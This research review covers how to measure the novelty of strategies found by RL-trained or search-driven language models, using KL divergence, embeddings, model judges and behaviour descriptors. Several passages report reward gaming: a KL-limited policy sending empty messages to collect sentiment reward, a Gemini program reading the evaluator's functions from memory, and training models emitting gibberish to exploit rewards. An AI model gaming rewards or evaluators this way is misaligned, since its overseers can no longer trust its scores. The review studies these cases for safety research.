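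The base model assigned a low probability to few of these tokens. At positions with high divergence, the DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and for SimpleRL that share was nearly zero. The base model's tokens that were put back into the trained model's responses also looked plausible in context, but they derailed the reasoning. A reader looking for odd words would have missed most of the choices that decided the result.

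A series of mildly surprising choices can still be very unlikely as a whole. If 38 tokens each had a base probability of one in three, their joint probability would be about 10⁻¹⁸. That is the probability of one exact sequence, and many other sequences may lead to the same method or answer.

The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the swaps led to a different strategy or just prevented mistakes. Finding the decisive positions also required a trained model for comparison, which a search that leaves the model's parameters unchanged does not produce. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies "decision points" where the model's entropy exceeds a threshold, which requires only one model. But Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also changed tokens where the base model's entropy was low, which an entropy threshold would miss.

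### A small KL budget can buy a different strategy

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) treats the gap between total and per-token measures as a safety problem. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning commonly penalise its KL divergence from the base model, to keep the trained model, or policy, close to the human behaviour that the base model imitates. KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a policy can match the base model at almost every token and concentrate all of its permitted divergence in a few.

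Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator that predicts what a person will do next by weighing every computer program that could have produced the person's past behaviour. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The theorem covers any goal that a program can score and any kind of event that has never happened before. When such an event occurs, for any target score below the best possible one, there is a policy that achieves it while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. This limit is roughly the length of the program needed to describe the goal, the event and the target score. It does not depend on how long the policy then runs, or on whether the imitated people would ever act that way.

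For each program in the imitator's mixture, the proof constructs a variant that behaves identically until the new event occurs and then switches to pursuing the goal. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot lower the variant's weight relative to the original's. The imitator therefore gives at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to programs that make the switch, and the KL divergence of the goal-seeking policy cannot exceed Δ bits. With Δ = 20, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats, about the same as for the one-in-a-million strategy above, however many steps the policy then takes.

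More training data helps very little. As the record of past behaviour grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines in a chat, and the base model wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive the tone of each student reply was, and the teacher received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each chat ended at 256 tokens. The researchers built the policy so that its total KL divergence from the base model over a chat could not exceed a budget of either 10 or 20 nats. They ran three training runs with the 20-nat budget and four with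 the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

The policies learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to send one when the teacher does, so a chat of empty lines collects many such rewards. With a limit of 20 nats, the policy used some on the first few empty messages and almost none on later ones, because after several empty lines the base model itself predicts another. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy had too few nats to change the spacing and could not always force empty replies, but it still used most of them to move the chat towards empty messages.

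This is the clearest experimental case of predictable text with an unusual strategy. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, and most of the silent lines were highly predictable from the lines before them. In pairwise comparisons of chats, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues then asked how often real teachers behave like this. Because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a policy that always fell silent could stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model did so in at least one chat in 22,000. The researchers consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed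 within 10 nats of the base model, which was trained to imitate human text. They relied on their judgement about real conversations and did not count silent teachers in any training data.

Longer chats did not make the behaviour less extreme. The researchers retrained the policies on chats of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The researchers advise developers to limit total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

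The paper acknowledges that Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm and that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test the theory directly. The theory holds that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple because a short program can describe the pursuit of reward. The experiment does not confirm this, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. As a remedy, the paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version at a conference on uncertainty in AI, and there seems to be no published replication of the teacher experiment.

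The budgets apply to policies. A policy that always returned the same ordinary 1,000-token plan would have a KL divergence equal to the plan's surprisal, about 500 nats, so no 20-nat budget would allow it. A policy that varies its wording as the base model does avoids this cost. If q always uses strategy c, then

KL(q‖p) = −ln P(c|x) + KL(q‖p_c),

where p_c is the base model's distribution over texts in c. This is the formula from *The Invisible Leash?* with a strategy in place of correctness. When q words the strategy just as the base model would, the last term is zero and the KL divergence equals the surprisal of the strategy. A total budget of 20 nats thus limits such a policy to strategies with a probability of at least one in 485 million. Total KL divergence can therefore measure the rarity of a strategy much better than the surprisal of one text can, but only for a process that someone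 can run many times and whose output probabilities they can compute.

Summarising a single text might remove some of the wording. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested that text should look normal at every scale, from individual tokens to a high-level summary. The commenter suspected that the strange low-KL chats would have strange summaries, but noted that someone would need to test this. The idea fits the table of text lengths above, in which a rare choice is three times the usual variation at 20 tokens. But whoever writes the summary has to decide what to keep, and could hide the strategy by writing "reorganise check-in" instead of "delay check-in until a doctor is free".

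### How finely to draw the classes

The best argument for staying with likelihood is that it does not depend on how finely someone divides strategies into classes. Suppose 5% of the base model's plans change check-in in some way, and one in a million uses late check-in. The strategy in the found plan has a surprisal of 3.0 nats if all changes to check-in count as one strategy, and 13.8 nats if late check-in is its own class. The total surprisal of the 1,000-token plan is 513.8 nats under either classification, because changing the classification only moves nats between the strategy and the wording. A researcher who wants a result to look novel can search for a classification that has this effect, but cannot change the token probabilities of a fixed model and prompt.

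This is a good reason to fix the rule before looking at the solution, but it does not make likelihood a measure of strategy. Using total surprisal means adopting the finest possible rule, which puts every text in its own class, so changing a comma creates a new strategy. Everyone can apply that rule in the same way, but the result measures only how unlikely the exact text is.

Very fine rules also make strategy probability misleading. Twenty yes-or-no choices, each a coin flip for the base model, produce about a million different plans, each with a probability of about one in a million. If every combination counts as a separate strategy, even an ordinary plan is extremely rare. Subtracting the average strategy surprisal of the base model's own plans under the same rule corrects for this. In the coin-flip case, the difference is zero. If the model's usual plans for the clinic average 2 nats,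 the surprisal of late check-in still exceeds that average by 11.8 nats.

The average in this correction is the entropy over classes, which Kuhn and colleagues estimated for meanings from small samples. Estimating the one-in-a-million probability itself by sampling, however, would take millions of responses. The difference can also change with the rule that defines the classes, because merging late check-in with self-service kiosks lowers late check-in's surprisal far more than it lowers the average.

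Researchers can check how much a conclusion depends on the rule by repeating the analysis with coarser and finer classes. In a related check, Wang and colleagues removed 30% of their directing phrases at random and found the same trends. This shows that the result does not depend on particular phrases, but it does not test whether larger or smaller groups of phrases would have given a different result. For a single found solution, the most convincing result would be a strategy that stays rare as the classes become coarser, until they merge plans that a reviewer would want to tell apart. In the clinic example, this happens when late check-in and self-service kiosks fall into the same class, since kiosks can shorten the wait itself and late check-in shortens only the recorded wait.

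## Embeddings and model judges, which read the solution

A solution's likelihood depends on how rare its wording is as well as how rare its strategy is, so many researchers compare what solutions mean instead. Some use an embedding model, which turns each solution into a vector and should give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Others use a model judge, a language model that takes the solutions as input and outputs whether they share a strategy. Both methods need only the text, so they also work for models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities.

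In the clinic example, "Betroth each ailment to its hour" and the plain suggestion to use booked appointments have very different likelihoods. A good embedding model should place them close together, and a judge told to ignore style should put them in the same class. Late check-in is a harder test because its plain version uses mostly the same words as ordinary advice about queues.

### From text to distance

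An embedding model encodes each solution as a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them. The similarity of two such vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and the embedding distance is 1 − cos(u, v). In two dimensions, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. Vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

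A found solution's novelty score is its distance to the nearest item in a reference set. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) uses a pool of the base model's responses to the same prompt as the reference set. It encodes only the first 8,192 tokens of each response, without the prompt, so a strategy that appears later has no effect on the score. Empty responses get a novelty of zero, so the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment would also score zero, even though silence was its unusual strategy.

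The distances can also be summarized in other ways. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which evaluates agents on machine-learning engineering tasks, computes the distance to the nearest earlier solution, the distance to the centroid (the average) of all earlier vectors, and the mean distance to all earlier solutions. The choice of measure can change which of two solutions ranks as more novel. Suppose half of the earlier plans share one vector and half share another. A new plan midway between the two vectors is more novel than a plan that repeats one of them if novelty is the distance to the nearest earlier solution, but less novel if it is the distance to the centroid.

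| Found plan | Nearest | Centroid | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an earlier plan | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Halfway between the two groups | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Only the nearest-item distance scores the copy zero. The other two score the copy as more novel than a combination nobody had proposed.

### Choosing the reference set

An embedding score shows only how far a solution is from the items in a particular set. *GENIE* (2026), a novelty measure tested on creative writing, defines novelty relative to a stated population of responses. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the known solutions to each task as its reference set. Late check-in could match an entry in a list of known tricks and still be far from everything the base model proposes. For novelty relative to a base model, the reference set has to be that model's own answers to the original task.

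The smallest distance also depends on the size of the set, because an extra sample can lower it but never raise it. The same solution therefore tends to look more novel against 16 samples than against 1,000.

Distance is also different from rarity. Late check-in may be close to self-service kiosks because both concern the front desk, even if the base model often suggests kiosks and almost never late check-in. On an open-ended task, the model's usual answers may be far apart. One can correct for this spread by scoring fresh answers from the base model against the same reference set. If a tenth of them are as far from the set as the found solution, its distance is not unusual.

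### Comparing output with a whole training corpus

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for an alternative to n-gram novelty, which counts a paraphrase as new. They used the training data as the reference set and tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with public training corpora, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

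They split the corpora into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and embedded every passage, which took nearly 8,000 GPU hours. For each generated text, they retrieved the 100 closest passages. They then cut the text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and used a more precise model, which compares texts token by token, to find the best match for each piece.

The raw similarities were hard to interpret because they varied systematically with length and subject, even for human text from outside the corpus. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the median score of held-out human text from a comparable source, cut into pieces of the same length. A calibrated similarity of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as this human text is, and a higher value means it is closer, and so less novel.

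Their main finding is that the models stay close to their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram counts like those of Merrill and colleagues suggest. When SmolLM continued a human document after 1,000 tokens, its text was about as close to the corpus as the real continuation, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer. Text that the models wrote without such context was closer still, at every length up to 500 tokens. This closeness does not prove that a model took an idea from the matching passage, because held-out human text also has close matches.

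Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, moved correct answers further from the corpus, most clearly in SmolLM2. In a blind check of 149 pairs of answers, a single human labeller agreed with the metric 83% of the time about which answer was more novel.

Davydov and colleagues recommend the method for comparing distributions, not for judging individual outputs, and their examples support this advice. One arithmetic problem is to find how long a car takes to travel 480 miles at half of 60 miles per hour. The base and instruction-tuned models use the same strategy, dividing 60 by 2 and then 480 by 30, yet their calibrated similarities are 1.31 and 0.73. The first answer therefore counts as less novel than human text and the second as more novel.

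Errors can also look novel. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the instruction-tuned model produced a warning about a blockage, which had a similarity of 0.51. The benchmark's reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, but the automatic scoring accepted the warning as correct.

Another example shows how much the reference set matters. When asked how many people are in its family, the instruction-tuned model replied that it is an AI and has no such information, and this reply scored 0.52. The reply looks novel compared with the original training corpus, but it is probably one of the most common answers an instruction-tuned model gives to that question, so it would not be novel in a search that started from that model.

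### Filtering near-duplicates during a search

Search systems use embeddings for the simpler task of avoiding testing almost the same program twice. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an evolutionary search that embeds the editable part of each proposed program and compares it with programs already in the same population. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, the system can reject the proposal or ask a model judge whether it is meaningfully different.

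Lange and colleagues tested the filter on a packing problem, in which a program must fit 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Rejecting proposals with an embedding similarity above 0.95 improved the search substantially compared with accepting everything, and adding the judge helped only marginally more. They concluded that embedding similarity is already an effective proxy for novelty.

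The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The judge receives only proposals that the embedding filter has flagged, so it can accept a flagged program but cannot reject one that the filter missed. Two programs with the same algorithm but different code may therefore both pass. When Lange and colleagues used the system to improve existing solutions to ten programming contests, scores rose by about 2.3% on average, but the improved programs often stayed algorithmically close to the originals.

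*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reused the filter and the judge, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, on five tasks and 12 simple search procedures. The procedures differed in how they chose earlier solutions and how they asked the model to revise them. The table gives the average best result over the 12 procedures.

| Task | No filter | Filter at 0.95 | Filter at 0.8 | 0.95 with judge | 0.8 with judge |
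|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling, cost in dollars (lower is better) | 91.94 | 95.79 | 91.68 | 95.93 | 94.82 |
| Cloud data transfer, score (higher is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Tour of 100 cities, length (lower is better) | 1,719 | 1,777 | 1,775 | 1,744 | 1,735 |
| Circle packing, score (higher is better) | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.34 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| Prompt writing, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

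Neither the filter nor the judge gave a consistent gain. Most differences fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but the filter without the judge made tours about 3% longer, with intervals that do not overlap. This is probably because a good tour often differs from a slightly worse one by a small swap, so an embedding model would score the two as near-duplicates. On circle packing, where Lange and colleagues had reported a large benefit, every filtered average was below the unfiltered one, though the intervals are wide. The two experiments used different models and search procedures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

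The same threshold also has different effects on different tasks. Without a filter, the average similarity between two solutions was about 0.98 for job scheduling and 0.60 for prompts, so a threshold of 0.95 would reject a typical pair of scheduling programs but accept almost any pair of prompts.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the filters generally made the solutions more varied, but they measured variety with the same embedding models that the filters used, so some increase was expected. Adding the judge could undo most of the increase. On job scheduling, the filter at 0.8 raised the average distance between solutions from 0.02 to 0.13, and adding the judge lowered it to 0.03. The judge's instructions, adapted from those of Lange and colleagues, tell it to count a change in numerical settings as a meaningful difference if the change could affect performance. That may suit a search,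 but it means that an old strategy with new settings counts as novel.

The quality of the first 15 solutions did predict success. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the budget for independent attempts and started the search from the best of them. This improved the results of three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve, by 2% to 21%.

One of their searches also found a strategy of the kind that worries safety researchers. On the data-transfer task, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that looked for the evaluator's functions in memory and used them to test candidate answers. The researchers discovered this by reading programs, and they excluded suspiciously high scores from the results. A near-duplicate filter would not flag such a program, because the filter is meant to let unusual programs through.

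### Sorting solutions into strategy classes

A model judge can compare solutions two at a time or sort a whole batch into groups. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a judge that reads a problem and two responses, may reason briefly, and answers whether the strategies differ. Eight solutions require 28 such comparisons, and the answers may be inconsistent. For example, the judge could find that A and B share a strategy, and that B and C do, but that A and C don't. Sorting the whole batch avoids this inconsistency because the judge is told to put each solution in exactly one group.

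A researcher can estimate how rare a found solution's strategy is by giving the judge the solution and many samples from the base model. The share of samples that the judge puts in the same class as the found solution estimates the strategy's probability. If none of 1,000 samples falls in that class, the probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a surprisal of at least 5.8 nats.

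Small errors by the judge can overwhelm this estimate. If the judge wrongly puts 1% of ordinary clinic plans in the late check-in class, a strategy with a true probability of one in a million would appear to have a probability of about one in 100. This understates its surprisal by 9.2 nats, and drawing more samples would not correct the error.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes nearly the comparison this report is about. It drew 16 responses to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 16 from a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. A language model described the strategy, or "route", in each response, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. The trained model used fewer distinct routes per question, but some of its routes were absent from the base model's 16 responses. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a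 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples, so many of these routes may not be rare for the base model.

### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, built a judge's classes into training. Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, modifies the common form of RLVR that compares the answers within a group. They sample eight answers to each problem, and a larger model, usually from the same family, groups them by strategy. Its instructions for mathematics require "strictly high-level" criteria and exclude differences in sub-steps. Each answer then receives the training weight

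(1/f^α) × (r − μ)/(σ + ε),

where r is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, f is the number of answers in its strategy class, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The setting α runs from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct. Ordinary training gives each correct answer a weight of about 1 and each wrong answer about −1. If three correct answers use coordinates and the fourth uses a symmetry argument, then with α = 1 the three get a weight of 1/3 each and the fourth keeps its full weight.

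The formula also divides the penalty for wrong answers among those that share an approach. Three wrong answers with the same approach get −1/3 each, while a wrong answer with an approach of its own gets −1. The formula therefore penalizes an unusual failure more than a common one, which could discourage a strategy that needs several attempts before it works.

"Rare" here means rare among eight answers from the model at that point in training. A strategy that the model almost never proposes is absent from most such groups, so the method can do little for it.

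Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, over all k from 1 to K. The table shows this average for Qwen2.5-7B. "Ordinary RL" is the same kind of training without the strategy weights.

| Benchmark | Starting model, K = 64 | Ordinary RL, K = 64 | Uniqueness-aware, K = 64 | Starting model, K = 256 | Ordinary RL, K = 256 | Uniqueness-aware, K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
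| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

At K = 256, ordinary training fell below the starting model on three of the four benchmarks, which fits the pattern Yue and colleagues reported. Uniqueness-aware training avoided that loss, although it only tied the starting model on Humanity's Last Exam. Hu and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to compare uniqueness-aware training with the method from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which concentrates training on high-entropy tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, uniqueness-aware training led 0.217 to 0.205 at K = 64, but only 0.264 to 0.261 at K = 128.

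Pass@k does not depend on the judge, so the model cannot have achieved these gains merely by learning to raise the judge's scores. But pass@k measures only correctness, so the gains do not show that the model uses more strategies.

For more direct evidence, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and listed the distinct methods for each. They matched the model's correct answers from 32 samples per problem to these methods by hand. The trained model covered more methods than its starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of the five methods to all five.

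This comparison leaves out the model with ordinary training, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding rare strategies. A model that answers correctly more often also has more chances to show a second method. Hu and colleagues did not report a check by a model judge that played no part in training. Such a check matters because Lee and colleagues, using a different training method, measured a much larger loss of variety with a judge of this kind than with the judge used in training.

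### Why some researchers prefer judges

Many researchers prefer judges because they can tell a judge what to ignore. Hu and colleagues give the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers may use the quadratic formula, one showing every step and the other simplifying at once, while a third may factor the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3). They argue that token entropy or embedding distance can treat the first two as different, although only the third uses a different strategy.

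A judge can also apply a definition that other people can read and dispute. An embedding model's measure of similarity comes from its training, and readers cannot tell from a cut-off of 0.95 which differences count. A researcher can instruct a judge to treat two plans as the same if they lower the recorded waiting time by the same mechanism, which should separate late check-in from kiosks. To repeat the analysis with a coarser or finer definition, the researcher only has to change the instruction.

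Current definitions differ in how they treat intermediate steps. Hu and colleagues tell the judge to disregard sub-steps, whereas *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* counts two solutions with the same general approach as different if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also considers both the overall approach and the techniques at key steps. It has a separate class for unintelligible text and for answers that skip the reasoning, because models in training sometimes produced these to exploit the reward. Without that class, a judge could mistake unintelligible text for a rare strategy.

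Some methods make the comparison more explicit by dividing it into parts. *InnoGym* has an agent summarise each solution in a standard form and then score differences in method along a few dimensions. *GENIE* describes each response by how it answers questions written for that prompt. In the clinic example, one question might be "When does the recorded wait begin?" Late check-in and kiosks would get different answers, but someone has to think to ask the question.

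## Behaviour descriptors, which run the solution

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers recording what a solution does when someone runs it. In a simulated clinic, both wordings of late check-in would produce the same numbers. Self-service kiosks would produce different numbers, because patients would check in much sooner after arriving.

Running a solution can also correct a misleading impression from reading its code. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, describe two programs that a search wrote for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. One program's formula for choosing the next city included a term called "future potentials", but a bug set that term to zero. The other program gave distance so much weight that no other factor affected the choice. Both therefore always went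 to the nearest unvisited city. A model judge reading the code could easily have put them in different strategy classes.

### Novelty search

Behaviour descriptors come from research on evolving robot controllers. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each robot by how close to the goal it finishes. In their harder maze, this scoring led the search into dead ends near the goal, because the successful route first passes through areas that score much worse. Lehman and Stanley instead ignored the goal and selected the robots that behaved most differently from earlier ones.

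Their descriptor is the robot's position when its 400 time steps run out. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where the sum runs from i = 1 to k.

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and dist is the straight-line distance between end positions. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. A robot enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which adjusts during the search. Every robot also has a 0.1% chance of entering whatever its novelty.

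Suppose 40 robots have already got stuck in one corner. Another robot that stops there scores close to zero, however unusual its route or its neural network. A robot that stops in an empty corridor scores 30 if the 15 nearest earlier stopping points are 30 units away on average, even if the corridor is further from the goal than the corner. Once the search has tried the easy ways of hitting a wall, robots can score well only by getting further through the maze.

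Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal and four for random selection. The advantage depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed two of them in *Abandoning Objectives*, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in two. Without those walls, a robot could end somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, which required no skill at navigating the maze.

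The 2011 paper also tested other descriptors in the enclosed hard maze.

| Descriptor | Robots that count as the same | Result of novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| End position | Those that stop at the same point | 39 of 40 runs solved, after 35,109 evaluations on average |
| 200 positions along the route | Those that follow the same route at the same pace | No significant loss of performance |
| End position on a 4-by-4 grid | Those that stop in the same square | 117,107 evaluations on average |
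| Final distance from the goal | Those that stop equally far from it, in any direction | 11 of 40 runs solved |

Two robots that reach the goal by different routes are identical under the first descriptor and different under the second. Which descriptor to use depends on whether the route matters, and the maze task does not determine this.

The last descriptor is the goal score itself, which groups robots from unrelated parts of the maze. In the clinic, using recorded waiting time as the descriptor would have the same effect. It would group late check-in with any plan that lowered the recorded time by the same amount by treating patients sooner.

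### A grid of behaviours

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, divides the space of behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution found in each cell. Lecture slides on OpenAI's website summarise the procedure. The researcher chooses the grid's dimensions and divides each into ranges. The program then changes an existing solution, runs the result to find its cell, and replaces the solution stored there if the new one is better. It repeats this many times, and according to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, every stored solution is equally likely to be changed next.

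MAP-Elites searches for many good solutions that behave differently. Its grid could also help to measure novelty, because it gives an explicit rule for sorting solutions into strategy classes. Every solution falls into exactly one cell, so the classes cannot overlap. The share of the base model's samples that land in the found solution's cell estimates that solution's strategy probability without a model judge.

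In the clinic, the dimensions might be the share of patients with a booking and the minutes between arrival and check-in. Ten ranges for each would give 100 cells. The boundaries between cells are arbitrary, so plans with 19% and 21% of patients booked might fall in different cells. Each added dimension also multiplies the number of cells by ten, so six dimensions would give a million cells, and even ordinary plans would rarely share one.

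*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) reports that in the vast majority of the literature, researchers choose the descriptor, and so the grid's dimensions, by hand for each task. A language model could instead supply the numbers by reading the solution, for example by rating how heavily a plan relies on bookings. This would extend the grid to plans that nobody can run, but the ratings could go wrong in the same ways as a model judge's. A model that read the code of the program with the "future potentials" bug might miss that the term had no effect.

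### Comparing the steps of two algorithms

Some descriptors record only the result of a run, so they can't distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort, which rearrange the input in different ways but return the same sorted list. To capture such differences, Zhang and Lu developed BehaveSim, which compares the intermediate solutions that two algorithms produce. It applies to algorithms that build or improve a solution step by step.

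The researcher runs both algorithms on the same problem from the same starting point and records the solution after each step. For a tour, each entry in the record is the list of cities visited so far. BehaveSim then measures the distance between entries, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. For orderings, Zhang and Lu use edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other. For numerical solutions, they use straight-line distance.

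One algorithm may take more steps than the other, so BehaveSim aligns the two records by dynamic time warping. This technique pairs their entries in order, allows one entry to pair with several consecutive entries of the other record, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. If that total is DTW(X, Y) for records X and Y, then

similarity(X, Y) = 1 − DTW(X, Y) / min(|X|, |Y|),

where |X| is the number of entries in X.

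For example, suppose a solution is a number between 0 and 10, and the distance between two solutions is their difference divided by 10. One algorithm passes through 0, 2, 4 and 6. A second passes through 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6. Dynamic time warping pairs both of its zeros with the first algorithm's single zero, so their similarity is 1. A third algorithm passes through 0, 4 and 6. The first algorithm's 2 now has to pair with a neighbouring value at a distance of 0.2, so the similarity is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93. The BehaveSim score averages such similarities over many problems and starting points.

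Zhang and Lu illustrate the need for this measure with two tour-building programs that differ in one function call. One uses argmin to pick the nearest unvisited city, and the other uses argmax to pick the farthest. They build very different tours, but their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, have a similarity of 1.0. Their perplexity would hardly differ either.

To compare BehaveSim with other measures, Zhang and Lu assembled 30 pairs of algorithms of four types. The table shows average similarities. "Jina" and "Qwen3" are embedding models, and the output comparison gives 1 if both algorithms return the same results and 0 otherwise.

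| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Syntax tree | Jina | Qwen3 | Output comparison | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different steps, same output (matrix multiplication with the loops reordered) | 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different steps, different output (nearest and farthest city) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps, same output (bubble sort with a loop and with recursion) | 6 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
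| Different code, different steps, same output (two sorting methods) | 18 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

On average, both embedding models rate similar code with different steps as more alike than different code with the same steps. A similarity threshold low enough to accept the typical rewritten program would therefore also accept the typical lookalike. BehaveSim gives 1.00 to all six pairs with the same steps and no more than 0.90 to any other pair. When Zhang and Lu recorded more of the run, taking the values of all the programs' variables, and compared those records with the Jina model, pairs with similar code averaged 1.00 whether or not their steps matched.

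These results are less impressive than they look, because Zhang and Lu built both the measure and the small test set. They treat algorithms that take the same steps as behaving alike, and BehaveSim gives any two identical records a score of 1, so it could hardly fail on the rewritten programs. Algorithms that share a strategy but take slightly different steps are harder cases. For example, two breadth-first searches of a tree score 0.69 if one visits left branches first and the other visits right branches first. Zhang and Lu label them as different, though many programmers would say they use the same strategy.

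The average similarity of 0.73 for similar code with different outputs comes from three pairs. The pair that chooses the nearest or farthest point scores 0.70. The other two pairs are versions of a heuristic for bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible. The versions in each pair differ only slightly in their settings, yet one pair scores 0.90 and the other 0.59. A small change of settings can therefore produce a lower similarity than reversing the rule for choosing the next point.

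This may be partly because the scale differs between problems. Two partial tours of t cities can differ by at most t edits. If the largest possible distance is set by the full number of cities, early entries always look similar, and two tours that never agree still score about 0.5. A score of 0.70 for a tour-building pair would then be well towards the bottom of the possible range.

How the records are compared also matters. Zhang and Lu ran several optimisation methods on a standard test function. When they compared the positions the methods passed through, conjugate gradient was closer to an adaptive version of Nelder–Mead, which uses no gradients. It was closer to Newton-CG, which uses conjugate gradient as a component, when they compared directions of movement instead. The comparison by direction fits the design of the algorithms better, but Zhang and Lu used a position-based comparison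 for their main results.

Zhang and Lu also used BehaveSim to keep programs varied in FunSearch, an evolutionary search that divides its programs into separate populations called islands. They assigned each new program to the island whose members behaved most like it. In three runs with GPT-5-nano, the best program's tours were 17.4% longer than the best known, down from 25.2%. Gains on two other tasks were smaller. The modified search also started from 100 sampled programs instead of copies of one and often combined programs from different islands, so the improvement did not come from the similarity measure alone.

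### Novelty in a study of 15 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, tested whether searches that produce more novel solutions get better results. They ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, for 30 rounds each, and analysed about 72,000 candidate solutions. They defined a solution's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier solution in the run, including the fixed set of solutions the run started from. The distance measure depended on the task.

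| Task | Distance between two solutions |
|---|---|
| Tours of 30 or 60 cities | The share of links between cities in one tour that are missing from the other |
| Prompts for summarising or simplifying text | Embedding distance |
| Equations for an oscillating system | 1 minus the average cosine similarity of their outputs on fixed inputs |
| Bin-packing rules | 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the scores they give containers in fixed test situations |

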